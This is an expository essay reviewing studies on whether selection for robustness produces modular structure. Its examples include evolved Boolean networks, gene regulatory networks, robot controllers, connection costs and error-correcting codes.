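Some of the evidence for a positive link comes from cancer patients. Takemoto and Kihara (2013), in *Modular organization of cancer signaling networks is associated with patient survivability*, reasoned that a robust cancer is one that withstands treatment. They took the signalling networks of 14 types of cancer from a public database and compared each network's modularity with patients' five-year survival rate. Survival was higher for cancers with less modular networks. The rank correlation was −0.65, and a correlation at least this strong would arise about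 1.4% of the time if there were no link.

Takemoto and Kihara adjusted each modularity score for size and density by comparing it with 10,000 randomised versions of the same network. Without the adjustment, the correlation was weaker, at −0.50, and chance could more easily explain it.

However, nobody disturbed these networks, and survival depends on much more than the structure of a cancer cell's network. *Hierarchical closeness-based properties reveal cancer survivability and biomarker genes* (Tran and Kwon, 2018) gives five-year survival rates of about 91% for basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and 6% for pancreatic cancer. A tumour on the skin is easy to see and remove, whereas pancreatic cancer has often spread before anyone finds it.

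Tran and Kwon also offer a competing explanation. In 16 cancers, survival was lower when the genes in the signalling network varied more in how many other genes they could reach. Simulated networks with more of this variation were more robust. They suggest that highly modular networks tend to lack this variation, which would make them fragile. Both studies attribute poor survival to the robustness of the cancer, but they differ on whether robust cancers are likely to be modular.

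In *Topological properties of robust biological and computational networks*, Navlakha and colleagues (2014) looked at the density of connections inside each module. Biologists have deleted yeast genes one at a time and found that about 19% are essential, meaning the cell cannot grow without them. Navlakha and colleagues sorted yeast genes into 50 modules by the process each gene contributes to, and treated a module as fragile if many of its genes were essential.

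Denser modules were more fragile, with a correlation of 0.70 between a module's density and its share of essential genes. The dense modules mostly carried out processes deep inside the cell. In the module that processes RNA for ribosomes, for example, 66% of genes were essential. Sparse modules tended to handle the cell's interactions with its environment, and only about 10% of the genes that organise the cell wall were essential.

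Navlakha and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much noise modules encounter. Modules in contact with the environment receive variable signals, and sparse connections stop a disturbance from spreading. Modules deep in the cell encounter less noise, so they can use dense connections, which are more efficient.

A simulation partly supported the idea. The researchers let a disturbance spread from node to node like a virus, removed the infected nodes, and measured how easily the remaining nodes could reach one another. Without infection, the best network connected every node to every other. As infection became more likely, sparser networks did better, but only up to a point, because very sparse networks broke into disconnected pieces when they lost nodes.

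If the explanation is right, noise favours sparse connections inside a group. That is not evidence that noise produces modules, since dense connections within groups are part of what makes a network modular. The measure of fragility also doesn't distinguish whether a yeast cell survives without a gene because the gene's process carries on or because a cell in a laboratory dish can do without that process. Only the first case shows that the process is robust. Navlakha and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as differences between the parts of the cell where the proteins work.

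### From correlation to cause

Even if every study had found the same correlation between robustness and modularity, the correlation wouldn't show that pressure for robustness produces modules. Modules might make systems robust, or something else might affect both. Hintze and Adami (2007), in *Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks*, evolved artificial metabolisms for up to 5,000 generations. Modularity rose in the long run while robustness to node loss and environmental noise fell. But the networks also grew from five genes to several hundred, and this growth could have caused both trends.

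Holme avoided this problem by setting the modularity directly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about cause, but it tests the effect of modularity on robustness and bears only indirectly on the reverse. Selection for robustness can directly favour modules only if more modular variants are more robust. In Holme's model, selection for robustness to widespread changes in concentration should therefore favour modules, while selection for robustness to replaced reactions should work against them. Holme suggests that the moderate modularity of real metabolism could be a compromise between these opposing effects.

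Negative correlations in random networks also don't refute the claim that selection for robustness produces modularity. Nobody selected those networks for robustness, and the most robust ones might be unusually modular even if modularity generally falls as robustness rises. The effect of selection also depends on which variants mutation supplies. For example, selecting the most robust of Truong and Kwon's edited networks would tend to favor those whose modularity had risen less than average. Only experiments that select for robustness can test the claim directly.

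## Does selection for robustness produce modules?

Several groups have evolved networks in computer simulations, measured their fitness under noise, and checked whether the fittest networks were modular. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) obtained the clearest positive result in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*. On a task with two independent parts, their networks split into two modules with noise and looked random without it.

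### Computing through noise

McCourt and colleagues used Boolean networks, whose nodes are each either 0 or 1. In their AND task, two input nodes start at 0 or 1 and all other nodes start at 0. After several updates, an output node should be 1 if both inputs started at 1, and 0 otherwise. At every step, noise flipped each node with about 1% probability. The researchers varied when they read the output, so a network had to hold the right answer rather than pass through it briefly. Fitness depended only on how often the answer was wrong.

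Under these conditions, a single node storing the answer for ten steps would have about a 9% chance of being wrong by the end.

McCourt and colleagues started 150 populations from random networks and reported the results for all of them. They did this for AND and for XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1. More than 80% of the evolved networks gave a wrong answer less often than noise flips a given node in one step, and the median error rate was nearly ten times lower than the flip rate. The low error rates come from error-correcting codes, which spread a message over many elements so that it survives errors in some of them. In a typical AND network, all eight nodes take one set of values when the answer is 0 and the opposite values when it is 1. If noise flips a node, the others restore the pattern within a step or two.

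These networks had little structure. Like the ribosome, they are counterexamples to the claim that every robust system is modular.

The codes also protected the networks from mutations, although the networks were not directly selected for this. McCourt and colleagues took networks that computed AND perfectly without noise, and called a mutation lethal if the network could no longer do so. Most mutations were lethal to networks without a code, but only a small percentage were to networks with one. Networks with a code survived three mutations in a row about as often as the others survived one. A network that survives most mutations can accumulate several on the way to a better design. McCourt and colleagues think this is why evolution found codes so reliably after sampling only about 10⁸ of some 10⁴⁰ possible networks.

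### Two tasks, two modules

Modules appeared when McCourt and colleagues gave the networks two ANDs to compute.

| Task | What the network computes | What evolved under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Single AND | One AND of two inputs | Little structure, with the answer spread over all the nodes |
| Parallel AND | Two ANDs with no inputs in common | Two modules with no connections between them |
| Shared AND | Two ANDs with one input in common | Two modules, with links between them only to pass on the shared input |
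| Sequential AND | Two ANDs, one of which uses the other's answer | Wiring that reflects the two stages, but one code for both answers, spread across the network |

The parallel task is the most informative because McCourt and colleagues repeated it without noise and changed nothing else. Without noise, the networks had no obvious structure, so noise must have caused the separation into two modules. These modules reach the maximum Q of 0.5 and are also functionally modular, since silencing one cannot affect the other.

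McCourt and colleagues suggest that noise puts extra nodes and connections at a disadvantage, because each extra node is another place where an error can start and each extra connection is another route by which it can spread. Without noise, a useless connection does no harm as long as the receiving node's rule ignores it, so selection does not favor removing it. Their suggestion matches the step in the argument for modules where selection removes unneeded connections. They also took networks that already computed a function of six bits without noise and evolved them further with noise. In the example they show, the network lost many of its nodes, and two of the remaining nodes became clearly separate from the rest.

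But networks also need connections to correct errors, so noise cannot make every connection harmful. In short runs of 50,000 generations, XOR networks reached low error rates only if each node could take input from four others, whereas three were enough for AND. Noise therefore seems to select against connections that spread errors without helping to correct them, such as links between two unrelated ANDs.

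The sequential task also contains two ANDs, but they are not independent. If the first answer is 0, the second must be 0 too, so only three combinations of answers can occur. McCourt and colleagues point out that storing each answer in its own module would be inefficient here. The two answers therefore ended up in shared storage, even though the same noise had separated the answers when they were independent.

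McCourt and colleagues give detailed statistics for the single AND and XOR tasks, but they give no comparable count of how many populations became modular on the tasks with two ANDs. They also found few precedents, and they cite only Høverstad's 2011 work on small neural networks as an example of modules arising from noise alone.

### One pattern of gene activity or two

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, also compared one task with two. They simulated networks of ten genes, and a network was fit if it settled into a target pattern, with certain genes on and the rest off.

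Robustness was part of this fitness measure, so selection always favoured networks that could recover from disturbances to their starting state. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner tested each network 500 times per target. Each time, they started it from a copy of the target in which some genes might have the wrong state, then scored it by how close it came to the target once it settled.

For the first 500 generations, networks had to produce only one target pattern. For the next 1,500, they had to produce that pattern and a second one, from different starting states. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations after the second target appeared. The five constant genes tended to end up in one module and the five switching genes in another.

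Modularity did not rise in populations that kept a single target pattern, although they faced the same kind of disturbance. It also didn't rise when all ten genes differed between the two target patterns, which left no constant group of genes to protect from a switching group. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner conclude that modules evolve because they reduce interference. A gene that must stay on in both patterns is likely to turn off by mistake if its main regulators are genes that switch.

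These results don't show whether the disturbances contributed anything. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, tested this with a similar model by setting each gene's probability of starting in the wrong state to 0, 2.5% or 5%. At 5%, about 40% of trials begin with at least one gene in the wrong state. Espinosa-Soto scored modularity by how many standard deviations a network's Q lay above the average for random networks with the same number of connections.

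With two targets, modularity increased even without disturbances, but it increased more when they were frequent. In separate runs with both targets from the start, Espinosa-Soto raised the probability of a disturbance from 1% to 5% halfway through, and the average modularity score rose from 2.01 to 2.64. With only one target, disturbances at the 5% rate did not make networks modular. Their average score, for the best grouping a search could find, was −0.44 in the first half of those runs and −0.63 in the second, so they were slightly less modular than random networks.

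In this model, disturbances changed where the connections were but had little effect on how many there were. With two targets, networks averaged 29, 31 and 30 connections at the three rates, close to the 30 that mutation alone would produce. Espinosa-Soto suggests that some links between the two groups do harm only when particular genes are on, and that disturbances make these combinations more common. Selection can then act against links that would otherwise have seemed harmless. Noise can therefore favour modules even without the cost of connections that McCourt and colleagues describe.

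### Arms and hands

Bongard (2011), in *Spontaneous Evolution of Structural Modularity in Robot Neural Network Controllers*, varied the order in which new tasks and noise were introduced to networks controlling a simulated robot with an arm and a two-fingered hand. The robot had to bring both fingertips to the edge of a round object. The object could be large or small and on the left or the right, which made four environments.

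Each controller had 14 nodes, two for each of the robot's seven joints. At the start the nodes registered the object's position and size, either accurately or with one of the 14 readings wrong, so each controller had 15 possible starting states in each environment. Bongard measured modularity by comparing the density of connections within the arm and within the hand to the density of connections between the two.

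In some runs, controllers had to cope with every possible sensor error in the first environment before they faced the second. Modularity did not rise during this stage, but it did once the controllers also had to succeed in a second environment. In other runs, controllers were exposed to all four environments with accurate sensors before any errors were introduced. Modularity rose substantially as environments were added, then slightly more as errors were added. In the runs that required the robot to come to rest in a fixed pose, connections were nearly 2.5 times as dense within body parts as between them by the end.

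Bongard attributes the modules partly to the structure of the tasks. Only the arm has to do something different if the object moves from left to right, and only the hand does if the object changes size, so controllers do better if the arm and the hand can act independently. Bongard suggests that sensor errors then increase modularity because extra connections within a module help to correct them. McCourt and colleagues instead emphasise that noise favours removing connections between modules.

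In the runs, coping with errors in one environment did not separate the arm from the hand. It may have produced modules that divided the nodes in some other way, but the measure would have missed them.

### The kind of noise

The experiments so far used evolution, but training networks by gradually adjusting their weights gives similar results. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, in which each output had to be a different function of one input. The networks had three layers of 32 neurons between the inputs and outputs. Every neuron could connect to every neuron in the next layer, so the network could either keep the four signals apart or mix them and unmix them later.

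Networks trained without noise, or with noise of the same strength in every neuron, mixed the signals. When the noise was stronger in more active neurons, as it is in the brain, the wiring separated into four modules. Dropout that switched off each neuron 5% of the time had the same effect, which supports the conclusion of the blog post about ants, at least for this task.

The mathematics shows why constant noise does not separate the signals. In a network with one hidden layer, noise of variance σ² in each hidden neuron adds an average error of

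σ² Σ w²

where the sum runs over all the weights from hidden neurons to outputs. Suppose two hidden neurons carry one signal each, with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the two outputs. The squared weights add up to 2. If each neuron carries an equal mixture of the signals instead, the weights could be (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and the squares still add up to 2. The noise does the same damage either way, so training has no reason to prefer separate signals.

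If the noise depends on activity, the added error becomes

σ² Σ w² |h|^α

where h is the activation of the neuron that the weight comes from, and α is 1 or 2 depending on how quickly the noise grows. The damage now depends on how active the neurons are as well as on their weights, so mixing can make a difference. It did not always do so. With α = 2, a network whose neurons simply added up their inputs still mixed the signals, even though each output only had to copy its input. "Noise in the activations" is therefore not a specific enough description of a perturbation to predict whether modules will appear.

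Qian and colleagues also changed the task so that the network had to combine two of the four signals, and they replaced the noise with a penalty on weights and activations that imitates its effect. When the network had to combine the signals before applying the four functions, the first set of connections had three modules and the later sets had four. When it had to combine them afterwards, only the last set mixed the two signals. The modules followed the structure of the task even where the task required some mixing.

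Noise also had a cost. As Qian and colleagues made it stronger, small networks became more modular but learned the functions less accurately.

### A robust network that nobody could explain

In *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*, Hampton and Adami evolved genomes that direct the growth of a neural network from a seed cell on a grid. Growth is partly random, so one genome produces a different network each time, and all of these networks have to work.

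Hampton and Adami wrote the first genome by hand. The network that grew from it computed NAND, which is 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise 1. When they removed half of a fully grown network, including the seed cell, it grew back within 80 time steps. The new network had a different shape but still computed NAND. Hampton and Adami had neither designed the network to regrow nor selected for this ability, which came from the way the network grows.

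Hampton and Adami then evolved the genome to make its networks compute two NANDs from three inputs, with both NANDs using the middle input. This task has the same layout as the shared AND task, on which McCourt and colleagues obtained two modules. Hampton and Adami expected evolution to duplicate the genes for the first NAND and adapt the copy. Two runs succeeded, and neither result looked like two copies of the original.

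One of the evolved networks computed its output in a compact area near the centre, using a shorter method than the ancestor's. It inverted each input and combined the results with OR, which is equivalent to "not both". The other network grew stripes of two kinds of cell, with connections so interwoven that Hampton and Adami could not describe how it worked. They noted that a full description was possible in principle, because they had access to the genome and every variable in the simulation.

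The second network suggests that robustness does not guarantee a design that people can understand. But it is weak evidence about selection for robustness, because fitness rewarded correct answers and, slightly, small size, rather than recovery from damage. The network may also contain modules that nobody has found, and two successful runs are too few to show which kind of design is more common.

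### Divisions already in the task

Wherever noise increased modularity in these experiments, the modules matched a division in the task. Sometimes researchers include such a division on purpose. In *Evolution of Networks for Body Plan Patterning*, ten Tusscher and Hogeweg (2011) thought the supposed link between modularity and robustness had not been tested enough, and simulated the evolution of the gene networks that lay out an animal's body. They selected separately for the body's division into segments and for the differences between its parts, so that modular networks could evolve.

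Other models combine noise with a goal that changes one piece at a time. In a linear version simple enough to analyse mathematically, selection for low sensitivity to noise balances the effects of different noise sources, and the resulting modules reflect the pieces of the goal. This shows that noise can help produce modules when goals change, but not that noise is enough on its own.

A divided task does not always produce modules on its own either. The parallel AND task and the four separate functions had the same divisions with and without noise, but the networks evolved without noise did not form modules that matched them. In Espinosa-Soto's model, two targets produced modules without any disturbance. The rules for updating the nodes may explain the difference. In McCourt and colleagues' networks, a node can have a rule under which one of its inputs has no effect, so a useless connection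 can be harmless until selection for robustness favours its removal. In Espinosa-Soto's networks, every active regulator adds to or subtracts from a gene's total input, so links between groups can interfere even without noise.

In these experiments, noise helped determine whether a network's wiring followed the divisions in its task, while the task determined where those divisions were. Selection for robustness produced no clear modules when there was only one simple task. The experiments therefore support only the narrower claim that pressure for robustness pushes a system towards modules when it has several largely independent jobs and noise can spread between them.

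How far this applies to organisms depends on how independent their tasks are. Digestion and breathing need different organs, but both rely on the blood, much as the two shared ANDs rely on one input. It is even harder to say how a large language model's task divides, because grammar, facts and reasoning may all contribute to choosing a single word. We cannot infer from a system's robustness which modules to expect, or whether to expect any, without knowing how its task divides.

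The networks in these experiments were also very small. The AND networks had eight nodes, the gene networks ten and the robot controllers 14. Simulating trillions of networks took McCourt and colleagues several months of computing time on graphics processors, and they could not evolve networks anywhere near the size of biological ones.

Modules are also harder to learn when the task is larger. Qian and colleagues estimate that, for a task made of D separate functions, the number of training examples a network needs before it becomes modular grows roughly as D × mᴰ, where m is the number needed to cover the range of one input. If m is 5, four functions require about 2,500 examples and ten require nearly 100 million. The estimate applies to networks that start with no information about how the task divides. Qian and colleagues suggest that brains avoid the problem because many of the divisions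 have already evolved and form during development, before the animal starts to learn.

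## What else makes evolved systems modular?

Modules can evolve in simulations that include no noise or damage. Biologists have proposed several causes of modularity, including goals that change one piece at a time, the resources that connections use, and the duplication of existing parts. Robustness and modularity may therefore have different causes, even in a system that has both.

### Goals that change one piece at a time

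The best-known alternative comes from Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, the work on which *Evolution of Modularity* relies. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs and switched the goal every 20 generations between

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

Both goals need the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine them. Switching goals changes the right answer for half of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that was perfect before the switch now gets half of them wrong. If the circuit computes each XOR in its own module, it can recover through a few mutations to the part that combines them. If the same gates contribute to both XORs, a mutation that corrects some outputs is likely to make others wrong.

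Circuits that evolved for one fixed goal were not modular, while those that evolved under alternating goals had a higher Q and adapted quickly after each switch. Kashtan and Alon reported the same effect in small neural networks that took input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on each side. The goal alternated between detecting certain patterns on both sides and detecting them on at least one side.

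The function the circuits had to perform changed, and they had to mutate before they could perform the new one. Biologists call this capacity to adapt quickly evolvability. It is different from robustness, which is the capacity to keep performing the same function when something disturbs the system.

*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studies changing goals in a model simple enough to solve exactly. For example, suppose a system multiplies its two inputs by weights a and b and adds the results, and the inputs (1, 1) should give 1. Any weights with a + b = 1 meet this goal. If the goal sometimes changes so that the inputs (1, −1) should give 1, the weights must satisfy a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 meet both goals, so a system that does well on both has to ignore the second input. With the first goal alone, and a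 penalty proportional to the square of each weight, the best choice would be a = b = 0.5, which mixes the inputs.

### A failed replication

In 2022 a team at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to repeat the retina experiment for a project it describes in a series of posts called *Selection Theorems*. Its networks were non-modular under both fixed and alternating goals, at every mutation rate and population size and with every selection method it tried. The team treated this as a tentative failure. It had not repeated the experiment with logic circuits, and it chose parents by a simpler method than Kashtan and Alon's.

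The team suggested two explanations. Its algorithm might have been unable to find modular networks, or repeated switching between the same two goals might favour networks tuned to that switch. A non-modular network in which one mutation turns AND into OR would recover as fast as a modular one, but it would have no advantage if given a third goal. The team therefore proposed drawing from a large set of goals with the same subtasks, so that a network would never be given the same goal twice.

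One reader tried something similar with gradual training instead of evolution. The network saw two handwritten digits, x and y, and had to predict ax + by, where a and b changed every ten passes through the data. When the reader replaced one digit, the network's activations changed, relative to their size, by an average of 0.55, compared with 0.68 in a network trained to predict x + y. That suggests slightly more separation, but the result comes from about four runs of each kind, and the reader was unhappy with the measure.

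No later post in the series is devoted to a completed replication. But Clune, Mouret and Lipson had already alternated goals on the retina task in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), and their networks became more modular, though less so when the goal changed slowly. The 2022 failure therefore probably reflects some detail of the set-up. Still, an effect that depends on such details is a doubtful explanation for modules throughout biology.

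Other models have also given weak or negative results. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, gene networks had to keep switching between target patterns, and no combination of settings made them more modular, even when only half the genes had to switch. *Why don't the modules dominate* (2018) notes that modular networks appeared in the original type of experiment but never took over the population, whereas in nature a modular structure becomes universal in a species once it has emerged.

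Real organisms offer some support for this, since bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks. But as Clune and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many environments change one piece at a time, or whether they do so often enough to matter.

### The cost of connections

Clune and colleagues tested whether pressure to economise on connections could produce modularity without any change in the environment. Connections take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. The evidence that organisms economise on connections is strongest for blood vessels and nervous systems.

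Networks evolved for 25,000 generations on the fixed task of detecting objects on both sides of the retina. In half the trials, selection depended only on performance. In the other half, it also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This cost affected selection only 25% of the time, so performance mattered more.

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
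|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials in which the best division separates left inputs from right | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with one node that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

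To explain the result, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including high cost with low modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favor modularity. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were highly modular.

The figures for adaptation come from separate trials that started with perfect networks. They do not isolate the benefit of modules, because the networks evolved with a cost also had fewer connections to adjust, and the cost stayed in place after the goal changed. A cleaner test would compare modular and non-modular networks with the same number of connections.

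Connection costs also raised modularity (Q) on a task that had no natural division because it needed information from all eight pixels at once. The increase was smaller than on the divided task. Modules that form this way need not do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman found that modules in their networks specialised only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable.

### Is it only sparsity?

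Removing connections makes a network sparser, which by itself tends to raise Q. In Espinosa-Soto's random networks of ten genes, the best grouping had an average Q of 0.28 with 20 connections and 0.14 with 50. Some of the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 in Clune and colleagues' experiment could therefore be a side effect of sparsity.

Sparsity alone would not produce nodes that solve exactly the left or the right half of the task. The modules also don't exist only because neighbouring pixels have short connections, which are penalised less. When Clune and colleagues randomised the positions of the inputs, the networks still reached a Q of 0.35, and penalising the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results.

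Espinosa-Soto found, using simulations and data from real gene networks, that sparsity was neither sufficient nor necessary for modularity. Real gene networks were more modular than random networks with equally many connections, and dense networks could also evolve modules. Sparsity amplified other pressures that already favoured modules, such as selection for a second pattern of gene activity. This fits the retina results, where penalising connections had a larger effect when the task could be divided.

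Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Modularity and sparsity*, tested the idea with a population of ten small physical robots that swam in a tank and had to collect light. Each robot had a different neural network with 60 possible connections. Robots that collected more light had more offspring, and they were not penalized for having more connections.

Over ten generations the average amount of light doubled, but neither sparsity nor modularity showed a trend. Within generations, selection acted more strongly on sparsity, especially in the connections to the motor outputs, than on modularity. Sparsity and modularity were correlated at 0.407, so selection for one would tend to increase the other somewhat. Livingston and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that modularity evolves as a by-product of sparsity.

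The evidence looks weaker than that, because selection on the motor connections reversed direction between two successive generations, and even random networks show a link between sparsity and Q. A programming error also made the robots' internal signals oscillate wildly. The most successful family of robots had no connections to the output that set how fast the tail flapped, and Livingston and colleagues suggest that this helped by removing a source of noise. If so, the benefit of sparsity in this experiment came partly from robustness, which makes it hard to separate sparsity and robustness as explanations.

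The robots may also have needed more time to evolve modularity. Livingston and colleagues designed a controller by hand with two separate modules, a Q of 0.5 and 7% of the possible connections. It collected nearly twice as much light as the best evolved robot. They also cite simulations in which Bernatskiy and Bongard selected for performance and penalized connections. Modularity evolved faster in these simulations when the starting networks were sparse.

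### Changing one trait without harming the others

In *Complex adaptations and the evolution of evolvability* (1996), Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg gave an influential account of why modules are useful. Most genes affect more than one trait, so a mutation that improves one trait may damage others. Modules limit this damage. Espinosa-Soto gives the example of Darwin's finches, in which separate sets of genes control the width and the length of the beak, so natural selection can lengthen the beak without changing its width.

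Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mutation in ten improves beak length. If each mutation also affects nine other traits that are already well adapted, and has a 50% chance of leaving each one unharmed, only about one mutation in 5,000 (0.1 × 0.5⁹) is an improvement overall. If beak length had a separate module, one in ten would still be an improvement.

This explains why modules are useful to a lineage in the long run, but not why they spread in the first place. Selection depends on how many offspring organisms have now. If a modular and a tangled design work equally well today, selection favours neither, and mutations may gradually add links between the modules. If modularity slightly reduces the number of offspring, selection removes it. With 0.1% fewer offspring per generation, the ratio of modular to tangled organisms falls to 37% of its starting value in 1,000 generations (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).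 If the environment changes every 20 generations, the ratio falls only to 98% before modularity becomes an advantage. Frequent change therefore allows selection for a benefit that would otherwise come too late. In simulations with alternating goals, modularity declines again once the goal stops changing.

*How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015) compares the problem to machine learning, where a model trained on past examples can do well on new ones if they share the same regularities. Its simulated organisms have 16 traits in four blocks of four. Each block has two versions, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible targets. If development evolves to vary each block as a unit, an organism could produce combinations that selection has never favoured before. This can happen without foresight as long as the parts of future environments vary in similar ways to those of past ones.

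Selection for evolvability cannot favor modularity until some variants are modular enough to adapt faster. Clune and colleagues suggest that a cost on connections could produce those variants even if faster adaptation gave no advantage. Their networks became more modular with both connection costs and alternating goals than with either alone.

Modules in a network may not improve evolvability if the genome lacks a matching structure. Huizinga, Mouret and Clune (2016), in *Does Aligning Phenotypic and Genotypic Modularity Improve the Evolution of Neural Networks?*, evolved genomes that generate all of a network's connections from a compact set of rules, so one mutation could alter every module. They tested the networks on a version of the retina task and on six tasks for a six-legged robot, such as jumping and turning. In general, performance improved only when they encouraged modularity in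 both the genome and the network. It remained unclear whether the two sets of modules had to correspond.

### When modules are inefficient or out of reach

An earlier study by Colin Tosh and Luke McNally found that whether modules do a divided task better depends on the size of the network, so better performance may not always explain why modules evolve. Their networks had to respond to 100 out of 256 inputs, and in the modular design each module processed part of the input before the network combined the results. With 25 nodes, the modular design did worse than one of two non-modular designs, but with 145 nodes it did better than both.

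In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh then let the connections of the larger networks evolve. After 10,000 generations, about half of the possible connections between the inputs and the next layer were present, but the networks were no more modular than shuffled versions of themselves. They also performed worse than networks of the same size with fixed connections, including the modular ones. Tosh varied the task, the network size, the mutation rates and the starting connections, but modules never evolved. The likely reason is that the networks had reached designs that no small change could improve, even though better designs existed.

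Duplication offered a way round this. Tosh trained a small network, copied it, gave the copy new inputs, and let both evolve further. Four rounds of doubling produced 16 modules. Performance dropped after each doubling but generally recovered to a higher level. Gene duplication could produce modules in organisms in a similar way, without selection for robustness. But Tosh's modules did much the same job on different inputs, so they are better evidence for structural modularity than for specialised functions.

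### Telling the causes apart

A system that is both robust and modular has three possible explanations, and more than one can be true. For example, connection costs could produce modules that happen to keep noise from spreading, and selection for robustness could then preserve those modules.

| Explanation | Experiment that tests it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness causes modules | Add a disturbance during evolution, change nothing else, and measure modularity | Noise produced separate modules on McCourt and colleagues' parallel AND task |
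| Modules cause robustness | Set the modularity directly, then disturb the system | In Holme's model metabolism, modules helped against some disturbances and hurt against others |
| Another pressure causes both | Add that pressure without any disturbance, then measure both modularity and robustness | Connection costs raised modularity on the retina task, but the main tests measured adaptation to new goals, not resistance to noise or damage |

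A rise in modularity during evolution does not distinguish between these explanations. *Towards Understanding the Link Between Modularity and Performance in Neural Networks* (2022) found that modularity rose significantly under NEAT, a method that evolves both the weights and the structure of a network, and took this as a sign that selection favours modules. But NEAT networks start small and grow, which could also change their modularity.

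Ten Tusscher and Hogeweg came closer to a test, because they measured robustness, evolvability and modularity together in their simulations. Some of their gene networks evolved the body's segments first and the differences between its parts later, while others evolved both at once. With more mutation or noise, the segments-first networks became dominant. These networks used largely independent modules for the two jobs, and they were also more evolvable, apparently as a by-product of their robustness. Measures based on wiring alone did not detect the modules. The result supports the view that pressure for robustness can favour modules, although the researchers had again divided the task in two.

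A fuller experiment would evolve networks with noise, with a connection cost, with both and with neither, then measure modularity and robustness in each case. If noise favours modules only because it removes connections, its effect on modularity should disappear when every network has to keep the same number of connections. Espinosa-Soto's results suggest that some of the effect would remain, since disturbances raised modularity in those simulations while the number of connections hardly changed.

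The condition with a connection cost but no noise would be the most informative about organisms. Connection costs might make a network more robust by removing paths that spread errors, or more fragile by removing backup connections. If they make it more fragile, a brain's modules could come from the need to save wiring, while its robustness came from the spare connections it still kept.

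## How can a system be robust without separable parts?

The ribosome and the evolved AND networks suggest that a robust system need not be modular. People can also deliberately build robust systems without modules and calculate how much damage they withstand. These calculations show that the argument for modules is incomplete, because connections can spread errors but also let components correct one another.

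### Two effects of a connection

Suppose a node takes three inputs, each of which is independently wrong 1% of the time. If the node works only when all three are right, it fails with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If the inputs are three copies of one signal and the node follows the majority, it fails with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. A node with a single input would fail 1% of the time, so adding two connections triples the risk in the first case and divides it by more than 30 in the second.

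In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), John von Neumann extended this to nodes that can themselves malfunction. If each input is wrong with probability η and the node malfunctions with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η. This bound falls to ε + 3η² if the node votes on independent copies.

The difference matters most in long computations. A signal that passes through 50 relays, each of which flips it 1% of the time, arrives wrong about 32% of the time. If each relay instead takes the majority of three independent copies of the signal, the error rate settles at about 1.03%, however long the chain. But if these relays malfunction at least one time in six, errors build up until the output is no better than chance.

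One way to make copies independent is to keep them physically apart. In triple-modular redundancy, a computer design that Lyons analyses, three identical modules do the same job and a voter outputs the majority answer. A module can be anything from a single logic gate to a complete computer. This design is robust because of its separate parts, but they are interchangeable copies, not functional modules.

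Using separate copies takes many components in long computations, because each further step roughly triples the number. Fifty steps would take about 3⁵⁰, or 7 × 10²³. Von Neumann called this impractical and proposed sending each signal along a bundle of many lines. The bundle represents 1 if nearly all its lines are on and 0 if nearly all are off. To remove errors, the machine splits every line into three, shuffles the lines, and takes a majority vote in each new group of three. If the voting nodes work perfectly and 20% of the lines are wrong at first, 10.4% are wrong after one round, 3% after two and 0.3% after three.

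The bundle corrects errors only because shuffling makes each vote mix lines from different originals. Three lines that come from the same original always agree, so a vote among them would just repeat their shared value, right or wrong. Isolating the groups would therefore stop the correction. The whole machine could still have modules on a larger scale, since each bundle replaces one wire of an ordinary circuit.

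### Codes that separate and codes that mix

Error-correcting codes involve the same choice between separating and mixing. The simplest is the repetition code, which stores the message 1011 as 1011 1011 1011. To read a bit, one takes the majority of its three copies. The copies of one bit don't depend on any other bit, so the code divides into four independent groups of three.

In 1950, Richard Hamming invented a more efficient code, which protects four message bits with only three check bits. Each check bit is chosen so that it and three of the message bits together contain an even number of 1s.

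| Check bit | Message bits it covers | Value for the message 1011 |
|---|---|---|
| A | First, second, fourth | 0 |
| B | First, third, fourth | 1 |
| C | Second, third, fourth | 0 |

Suppose noise flips the second message bit, so that the message reads 1111. The groups checked by A and C now each contain an odd number of 1s, while B's group still contains an even number. Only the second bit is in A's and C's groups but not in B's, so it must be the wrong one. Each message bit has its own combination of failed checks. If only one check fails, the check bit is wrong.

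If each stored bit is wrong 1% of the time, an unprotected four-bit message contains an error 3.9% of the time. The repetition code uses 12 bits to reduce this to 0.12%, and the Hamming code uses seven to reduce it to 0.20%.

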